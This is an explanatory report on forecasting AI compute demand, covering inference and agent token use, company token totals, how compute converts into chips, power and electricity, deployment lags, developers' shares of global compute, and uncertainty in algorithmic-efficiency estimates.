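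Video models usually start from noise and refine a whole clip over many passes. Each pass covers every part of every frame, so the compute rises with the clip's length, its resolution, and the number of passes. These compute needs may already have affected what companies offer. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* mentions OpenAI's decision to scrap its video-generation model in an account of how the company was rationing scarce compute.

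Agents use a lot of compute because they work in steps, and the model processes the history of the task again at each one. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to fix a software fault, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, code and test results. The model receives 2,000 tokens at the first step and 100,000 at the last. Over the whole task it processes 2.55 million tokens, about 5,000 times as many as in a 500-token chat.

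Operators can avoid most of that arithmetic by keeping the KV cache between steps. The chips then process only the 100,000 new tokens, which is 200 times as many as in the chat. The cache still takes up memory, even while the agent waits for a test to finish, and the chips still read it for every token they generate. Token totals for agents can therefore greatly overstate the arithmetic, and they are a poor guide to memory use. In its estimates for coding work, Epoch AI assumed that 80% of input tokens came from a cache.

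Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, the number needed to match the training compute in the example. That is more than 20 million tokens per employee per day, although most were probably input and many may have come from a cache.

Because agents need so much memory, analysts can estimate capacity from memory instead of FLOP. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* does this for the AI chips shipped through 2027. Their memory could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once if the agents run leading models, or billions if they run efficient open models.

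### How many tokens companies process

Google's chief executive regularly announces how many tokens the company processes. According to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion in spring 2024 to about 480 trillion a year later, and had passed 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, nearly seven times the previous year's figure. Google also reports the traffic that outside developers send directly to its models. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put this at 7 billion tokens a minute. A year later it was nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). In May 2026 this traffic made up only about a quarter of Google's total, and the rest came from other sources, including Google's own products.

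The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that such token totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real use. The total can rise because models write more reasoning for the same questions, with no increase in users or in the value they get. This is a good argument against using tokens to measure popularity, but it matters less for estimating compute, since chips have to process the extra tokens whether or not anyone benefits.

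Google does not say which models process the tokens, which is a more serious problem for compute estimates. Processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens would take 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP on the 400-billion-parameter model, more than 50 times the compute used to train it. On a model with 32 billion active parameters, it would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even smaller models probably process many of Google's tokens, because the company adds AI summaries to search results for billions of people.

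Global estimates rest on weaker evidence. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research publication Exponential View that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, four times Google's traffic. Weekly use of OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March 2026, partly because of coding tools. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who choose among competing models, and most chatbot users never use it.

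Epoch AI concludes from such evidence that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold. Tenfold looks high for Google, whose token total grew less than sevenfold in the year to May 2026 and whose developer traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter. Even 4.6-fold growth outpaces the 3.4-fold growth in capacity. The comparison is imperfect because a company that moves its users to smaller models can serve many more tokens with the same chips. Epoch AI acknowledges it does not know how much of the growth comes from small models.

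*The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports more direct signs of a shortage. Amazon blamed capacity constraints for limiting its growth, and OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute. Under these conditions, the number of tokens processed measures what companies supplied, and demand at the same prices may have been considerably higher.

### How companies divide their compute

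Few companies reveal how much of their compute goes to inference. The available figures, all from Epoch AI's analyses, suggest that the share is higher at companies with more customers.

| Company | Period | Inference as a share of R&D and inference compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 29% | Estimated spending |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Roughly half | Estimated compute use |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% | Press reports of company projections |
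| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 21% | Stock-exchange filing |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 5% | Stock-exchange filing |

OpenAI's figure for 2024 is based on spending of roughly $5 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on inference. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used a reported $4.1 billion for training and estimated inference spending from the company's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which implied that serving customers would cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treated all of that cost as inference compute, so inference's true share of compute spending may be a little lower.

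The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, because they account differently for sales of their models through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for that compute and booked only 20% of the revenue, so its share leaves out some of the inference on its models.

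Newer accounts give larger totals but don't clearly separate the cost of serving customers from other compute costs. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and its revenue at 1.72 times that, or about $17 billion. At the 2025 ratio of 60% of revenue, serving customers would have cost about $10.2 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill. Anthropic's margin must have risen, so the 2025 ratio can't be used to estimate serving costs from the new revenue.

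OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, first reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, have a similar limitation, because payments to a compute supplier do not show what the chips were used for. The commentator capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

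Nobody has measured how the world's AI compute is split between running models for users and other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so even with a perfect breakdown of OpenAI's use, forecasters would have to model the rest.

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will account for more than half of AI compute by 2030. It projects that data centre demand from inference will grow from 20.9 GW in 2025 to 93.3 GW in 2030, and demand from training from 23.1 GW to 62.2 GW, which would raise inference's share of the AI total from 48% to 60%. It is plausible that inference will pass half, because this shift is modest and OpenAI seems to have made a larger one in a single year. The gigawatt figures are much less certain because they depend on inference demand growing 35% a year for five years.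 Token volumes are growing many times faster than that, and it is hard to predict how much of the growth smaller models and better chips will offset.

### The trade-off between training and inference

Developers can, within limits, trade training compute against inference compute. A smaller model can often match a larger one if it trains on more text. Suppose a developer could get the same quality from 200 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens as from the example's 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The exact trade-off varies with the model and the data. Training would take 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% more than in the example, but each token served would take half as much compute.

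| | 400 billion parameters | 200 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total after serving 60 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total after serving 365 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The smaller model pays off after 60 trillion tokens. At a trillion tokens a day, the developer would save more than a third of the total compute within a year. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has a strong reason to train for longer than the quality of the model alone would justify. If few people are going to use the model, the extra training is a waste. (A law that counted only training compute would rank the smaller model as the larger of the two.)

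Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for inference instead of training a larger model. They can let the model reason for longer or make several attempts. This adds little compute overall if only a few difficult problems need it. But if the 200-billion-parameter model wrote twice as many tokens for every task, it would lose its advantage in inference compute. Reinforcement learning complicates the choice because it uses training compute and often teaches the model to write longer answers, which increases inference compute too.

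Separate forecasts of training and inference compute are unreliable because developers' choices affect both. A forecaster who extrapolates from past training runs, then multiplies expected users by today's tokens per user and model sizes, assumes that developers will not change the balance between training and inference. If they train smaller models for longer, the training forecast will be too low and the inference forecast too high. If they rely more on reasoning at run time, the errors will be reversed. Longer reinforcement learning could make both forecasts too low. Treating the two errors as independent would therefore give a misleading range for total compute.

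More efficient inference may not reduce the total compute needed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing costs are falling quickly but usage is rising faster, so overall spending keeps climbing. Halving the compute per token would save no compute if the lower price led people to use twice as many tokens.

The boundary between R&D and inference is also becoming harder to draw. Pichai reported that Google's internal AI tools for software developers were processing more than three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. The chips were running finished models, but for Google's own staff, and some of the staff's work went into improving the next model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. One forecaster might count this compute as inference and another as R&D, so combining one's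 inference forecast with the other's R&D forecast could count it twice or miss it.

Many chips can handle both training and inference, so a planner can often forecast total compute and let companies decide how to split it. This is becoming less true as chips specialise. Google's latest generation has one chip for large-scale pre-training and another for inference, and a company that orders the wrong mix will find it expensive to correct.

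## Converting compute into chips, power and electricity

Estimates of training and inference compute are in FLOP or chip-hours, but grid operators need figures in megawatts. Analysts can convert FLOP or chip-hours to megawatts in five steps. They can also work in reverse, estimating compute from chip sales or installed power capacity.

### From FLOP to electricity

The chain of conversions is:

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

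Installed chips = chip-hours ÷ (hours available × share of chips in working order)

IT load = installed chips × IT power per chip

Site power = IT load × power usage effectiveness

Electricity = site power × hours × load factor

The training example needed about 39 million H100-hours, or 80 days on 20,000 H100s if none of them failed. If one chip in twenty were always under repair, the developer would have to install about 21,000 to keep 20,000 running.

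The third step must include more than the chip's own power rating. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the processors, memory and fans in its server also draw power. Epoch AI puts the server's power at 1,275 watts per H100 and adds about 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,453 watts per H100. The IT load of 20,000 H100s is therefore about 29 megawatts (MW).

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to its IT load, accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.1 to 1.7. The example needs 35 MW at a PUE of 1.2, and 32 to 49 MW across the full range.

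The load factor is the site's average power draw as a share of its maximum. At an assumed load factor of 80%, the 80-day run uses about 54 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. If the developer kept the cluster equally busy all year, the site would use about 245 GWh.

The load factor differs from utilisation, though the two are easy to confuse. Chips that achieve 35% of their peak arithmetic speed still draw much more than 35% of their peak power, because they also spend energy moving data. Nowicka (2026), in *From Chips to Grids*, a study of AI's energy needs in Europe, points out that cooling, networking and power conversion also continue even when the chips are idle. Using 35% as the load factor would put the run's electricity use at about 24 GWh, less than half the earlier figure.

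A tighter deadline raises the power needed but barely changes the electricity used. To finish in 60 days, the developer would need about 27,000 H100s and 47 MW. The run would still use about 54 GWh.

Serving users takes far more power and electricity than training. The 94,000 H100s in the inference example would need about 164 MW, nearly five times as much as the training cluster. At the same load factor, they would use about 1,150 GWh in a year, 21 times as much as the training run.

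The per-chip figure seems about right for a real site. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation by early 2025, which would have an IT load of 291 MW at that figure. Nowicka cites an estimate of 280 to 300 MW, which comes from earlier research published by Epoch AI, so it may share some assumptions with the per-chip figure.

### Why the chip generation matters

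A forecaster must decide which chips will run the computation before converting FLOP into megawatts. The table uses Epoch AI's power figures and H100-equivalent ratings.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (the H100's predecessor) | 0.93 kW | 0.32 | 2.9 kW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 1 | 1.45 kW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.87 kW | 0.66 | 1.3 kW |
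| Nvidia GB200 | 2.09 kW | 2.53 | 0.83 kW |

Each GB200 draws more power than an H100, but the developer needs fewer of them. At the same utilisation, about 7,900 GB200s could do the example training run in 80 days, with an IT load of 17 MW instead of 29 MW. A building with 100 MW for computing equipment could hold 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 121,000 H100s. A forecast based on today's chips for a building due to open in three years will therefore overstate the power needed for a given amount of compute.

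### Counting from chip sales

The bottom-up chain works for one model or service. Nobody has a list of all the world's models and users, so analysts estimate the global total by counting chips instead. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers the five largest makers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from the company's revenue, which was $102.3 billion for compute products in the year to January 2025. Nvidia does not consistently disclose how many chips of each type it sold, so Epoch AI uses executives' comments to investors to help split the revenue among chip types, then divides each type's revenue by its estimated price.

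How revenue splits between chip models greatly affects the compute estimate. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $25,000, a billion dollars of revenue represents 40,000 H100s. At $12,000 each, the same revenue would represent about 83,000 units of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, so those chips would add up to just 12,500 H100-equivalents.

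Most of the resulting estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident about Amazon, for which Epoch relies mainly on indirect evidence. Epoch leaves out small makers such as Groq and Cerebras and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Neither omission should matter much yet. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the total.

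Epoch AI used the same sales record to make a rough estimate of power demand. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. By this estimate, all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The multiplier is consistent with the bottom-up calculation, in which a 700-watt H100 needs about 1,740 watts at a site with a PUE of 1.2.

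However, 30 GW is what the chips would draw if all were installed and running at full power. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, they would use 263 TWh, more than half of what the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025. AI's actual use must have been far lower, because manufacturers sold about two-thirds of these chips during that year, and many ran for only a few months or not at all.

### From chips sold to chips running

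A chip counts as sold when its maker records the revenue, which can be months before the chip is used. This delay is called the deployment lag. The buyer may be a server manufacturer that still has to build the chip into a machine, which a data centre then has to install.

Probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, because of the lag between a chip's sale and its first use. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate takes this range from total sales one quarter before the end of the year (about 16 million) and two quarters before (about 12 million).

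A delay of three months makes such a difference because sales are growing so fast. If the total triples in a year, it grows by a factor of 1.32 in each quarter:

Chips running = chips sold ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years)

This gives 15.2 million for a lag of one quarter and 11.5 million for a lag of two, close to the figures from the sales record. In an industry growing 10% a year, a two-quarter lag would lower the count by only about 5%.

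There is little direct evidence on the length of the lag. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. That would favour the higher figure, but CoreWeave specialises in this work, and its installation time excludes the time a server manufacturer needs. Technical problems can also delay a whole generation of chips. Epoch AI notes that overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, after the servers had arrived.

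A single average lag can mislead even when the average is correct. Epoch AI imagines a case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start running almost at once. If that had been true of the 20 million chips, of which about 6.7 million were more than a year old, applying a one-year lag to all of them would give 6.7 million running. The real number would be about 11 million, because a third of the newer chips would also be running.

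### Checking the method on OpenAI

Analysts can check these conversions against OpenAI, because it disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the press has reported its spending. Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of Nvidia chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, adjusted for the deployment lag. Dividing the capacity by the power each type of chip needs gave an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

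The second estimate starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A yearly total reflects the average fleet during the year, which was much smaller than the fleet in December, so Epoch AI first estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year. If spending grew smoothly, that rate was about $24 billion a year. Epoch AI then divided by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. (These figures imply a price of about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour.)

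The two medians differ by only 6%, even though their ranges are wide. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending. Epoch AI prefers the estimate based on power because it needs fewer assumptions.

OpenAI did not say whether its 1.9 GW was IT load or the power of whole sites, but the comparison makes IT load more likely. If the figure covered whole sites, the fleet would come to just over a million H100-equivalents, around the bottom of the range estimated from spending. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figure means IT load.

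The same check works less well for Anthropic. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of its own, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The memo may also be wrong, since it came from a competitor. Epoch AI allowed for this uncertainty with a wide range of 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents.

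Analysts can set a lower limit on a company's compute by looking at the data centers it uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks large sites with satellite images and permits, and in September 2026 it covered about 44% of the world's AI compute. One Amazon campus in Indiana, where Anthropic is probably the only user, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total of a million or more is plausible.

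### Who uses the world's AI compute

The share of the world's compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025 depends on the deployment lag. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for each developer with the two figures for chips running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, millions (90% range) | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|
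| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |

The 51% is slightly too high. Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta start from the chips those companies own and assume a lag of about one quarter. Applying a two-quarter lag to them as well lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. But OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Including them would bring the share back to about half. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used under half is well supported if the lag was one quarter, but about as likely to be false as true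 if it was two.

Much of the remaining compute belongs to the same parent companies. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Some of that ran Google's Gemini models for business customers, and outside customers rented much of the rest. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that Meta used 50 to 60% of its GPUs for recommender systems, the large models that choose which posts and advertisements people see on its social networks. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, but it lists other likely users, including smaller language-model developers, companies that run open models, and groups working on images, audio, biology and robotics.

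Estimating the world's demand for compute from the leading developers alone gives too low a figure. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had about 6 million H100-equivalents, while two to two and a half times as many were running worldwide. Dividing by the five developers' share would correct the estimate for that date, but their share is changing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If those rates held for three years, OpenAI's compute would grow 64-fold and the world's 27-fold, so a forecast that applied OpenAI's growth rate to the whole world would be more than twice the correct figure.

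The difference in growth cannot last forever. Epoch AI describes two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow at those two rates. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from a level approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

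Adding up companies' announcements can also count the same chips twice. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX. The deal moved capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without adding to the world's supply of chips. A grid operator would also see little change in demand, since the chips stayed in Memphis.

### How fast capacity is growing

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

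These are rates for new sales, and the total stock can grow at a different rate. The stock tripled in 2025 partly because it was still small compared with that year's sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

Growth in compute comes from both more chips and better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the largest AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which together make about 2.5-fold annual growth. Google's recent chip shipments also grew in both ways. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the chips were more powerful on average, according to Epoch AI.

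Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. These rates equal annual growth of 3.3-fold in compute and 2.3-fold in power, so compute per watt at the largest sites has been rising by about 40% a year.

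Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Li measured agent capacity with an index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). Unlike H100-equivalents, this index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Its faster growth suggests that newer systems have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

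If both rates continued for two years, 8-bit compute would grow about sevenfold and agent capacity 21-fold. An estimate of how many agents the world could run would then be too low by a factor of three if it were based on H100-equivalents alone.

The shortage of inference capacity also looks less severe under the newer figure than under Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.4-fold growth. The newer figure matches the growth in outside developers' traffic to Google's models but is well below the estimated tenfold growth in world demand for tokens.

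## Why the estimates are uncertain

Some of the uncertainty in compute estimates is about facts that AI companies know but outsiders have to estimate, such as how much compute OpenAI used to train its latest model and which of Google's models process its tokens. Better disclosure would settle most questions about the present. It would settle few about the future, because nobody yet knows how many people will use AI agents in 2030, how efficient those agents will be, or whether investors will still be paying for new data centres.

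### What disclosure could settle

| Unknown quantity | Who knows it now | What disclosure would do |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a released model | Its developer | Remove nearly all the uncertainty |
| Tokens processed by each model | The company running it | Remove nearly all the uncertainty |
| Chips in use and their utilisation | Chip owners and their tenants | Remove most of it, if companies count in the same way |
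| Chips and power arriving in the next two years | Buyers and suppliers | Narrow it, though suppliers may deliver late and buyers may cancel |
| Later efficiency, adoption, new uses and finance | Nobody | Very little |

A single published number can narrow an estimate considerably. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity at the end of three successive years, and the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's chip fleet is 1.75 times the bottom. The ratio is higher for Google DeepMind (2.5) and Meta's AI laboratory (2.7) because the parent companies do not say exactly how they divide their chips between these laboratories and other work. Epoch AI knows even less about Microsoft's and Amazon's own model development, which could also be large.

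Electricity statistics have similar gaps. In *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review of more than 100 publications, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) found that most governments count data centres with other commercial buildings and do not collect separate figures for them. Most large operators publish their total electricity use, but few say how much of it goes to data centres. That share was 67% at Apple and 98% at Meta in 2023, so an analyst can't safely apply one company's share to another. The European Union now requires data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy performance every year.

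Kamiya and Coroamă estimated global data centre electricity use in 2023 in three ways. The best global studies gave an average of 335 TWh, national and regional studies added up to about 360 TWh, and data from 60 large operators gave about 340 TWh. They settled on a range of 300 to 380 TWh. Published projections for 2030 run from about 210 to 7,900 TWh. AI's part of the 2023 total was much less certain than the whole, with most estimates between 10 and 50 TWh.

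### How errors combine

The inference example arrived at 94,000 H100s by combining five uncertain numbers: users, tasks per user, tokens per task, active parameters and utilisation. Suppose each could be half or twice the best guess, and an error in one says nothing about the others. Some guesses will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The combined uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of factors:

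Combined uncertainty = 2^√5 ≈ 4.7

The service might therefore need 20,000 to 440,000 H100s. If all five guesses were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 32, but that is unlikely when the errors are independent.

Learning the exact number of users would reduce the uncertainty only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 4. A published token total would reduce it to a factor of 2.7, because it would replace the estimates of users, tasks per user and tokens per task, leaving only model size and utilisation uncertain.

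When one factor is much less certain than the rest, it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the result. If one number is uncertain by a factor of ten and four others by a factor of 1.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 11.5. Knowing the other four exactly would only reduce that to ten.

Errors in growth rates compound, so forecasts can diverge even if they start from a perfect count of today's chips. Five years of growth at 2.5 times a year, Epoch AI's rate for newly sold computing power, multiplies compute by 98. Five years at 3 times a year, the rate at which the installed stock grew in 2025, multiplies it by 243. The two forecasts differ by only 20% after one year, but by more than a factor of two by the fourth year.

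### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is probably the hardest to estimate. Developers find better model designs, training methods and data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to match the performance an older one reached with 10^25, researchers call this a tenfold compute-equivalent gain.

One way to measure the trend is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and see how fast that amount falls. Few models have both a known compute figure and a comparable score, so the estimated rates are erratic. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, mentions one of 30,000-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit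 that studies AI risk, uses this approach. Its 60-fold figure is an average over many score levels, with weights the analyst chose by judgement.

Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates the performance of hundreds of language models to their compute and release dates. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew roughly 2.8-fold a year. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated efficiency growth as much as nine times slower, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating.

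Published estimates for pre-training, including their error margins, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The post-training part of that guess is based on little data because few developers publish their post-training compute. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

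The apparent agreement among some of the better-known figures is weak support for any of them, because they cover both training and inference, which could easily improve at different rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three figures: the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The halving time describes pre-training compute, while *The Price of Progress* measures inference by dividing the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices.

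### Where the gains come from

A tenfold yearly gain would make a 2025 model a million times as efficient as a 2019 one. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain a gain that large, since the designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are not that different. Several groups have tried to find the source of the gains by retraining models with old and new methods.

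In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with different combinations of innovations and found a total gain of only 7.9-fold. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

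Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 models and could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Most of the other innovations contributed little. The extrapolation is long, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 models used about 10^22.

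If this is right, much of the measured progress comes from using more compute rather than from new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in training compute. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly gain when compared with a standard Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient. If progress does depend on compute in this way, a chip shortage would slow efficiency gains as well as growth in training compute, and a forecaster who treated the two as independent would understate the uncertainty.

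A compute shortage could slow research too. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this, but also noted signs that new methods had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested the idea by combining a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

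Multiplying those two gains gives 44, but the newest recipe and dataset together gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. The innovations they studied would have given a 21.7-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate studies will probably overestimate progress.

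Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less than it helped the small ones they trained. They also suspect that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach attributes less of the efficiency improvement to data. The analysis uses records from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant and about 2.2-fold with data improvements included. Gundlach thinks much of the gain from data came from using it better. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset many times, while newer projects train once on a larger one.

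Some estimates of efficiency gains also leave out compute used elsewhere. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

The table shows, for five of the estimates, how much compute a developer would need three years from now to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

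| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57× | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, statistical model | 2.8× | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho | All training, best guess | 10× | 10^23 |
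| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score level | 60× | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last figure would take a single H100 about two weeks at 35% utilisation, which is hard to believe. A rate measured over a short period, on models that learned partly from larger ones, need not hold for three years. Even without it, the answers differ by a factor of 260. (This matters for any law that sets a fixed compute threshold.)

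### When efficiency saves compute and when it does not

Efficiency gains have not reduced total electricity use so far. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. If the tenfold yearly fall in energy per AI task applied to everything the AI-focused centres did, they would have done about 15 times as much work as the year before. Major providers reported about three times as many active users, according to the IEA, so the work per user would have grown about fivefold. This calculation is rough because the centres also train models and the tenfold fall is for tasks of the same kind.

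The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. It can cancel part of the saving from greater efficiency, or all of it. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the compute and the price per task both fall by a factor of k, and the elasticity e stays constant, then:

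New total compute = old total compute × k^(e − 1)

Suppose the compute needed per task and the price per task both fall to a tenth of their current levels. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, people run about 3.2 times as many tasks and total compute falls by 68%. If it is 1, total compute stays the same. If it is 1.2, people run nearly 16 times as many tasks and total compute rises by 58%.

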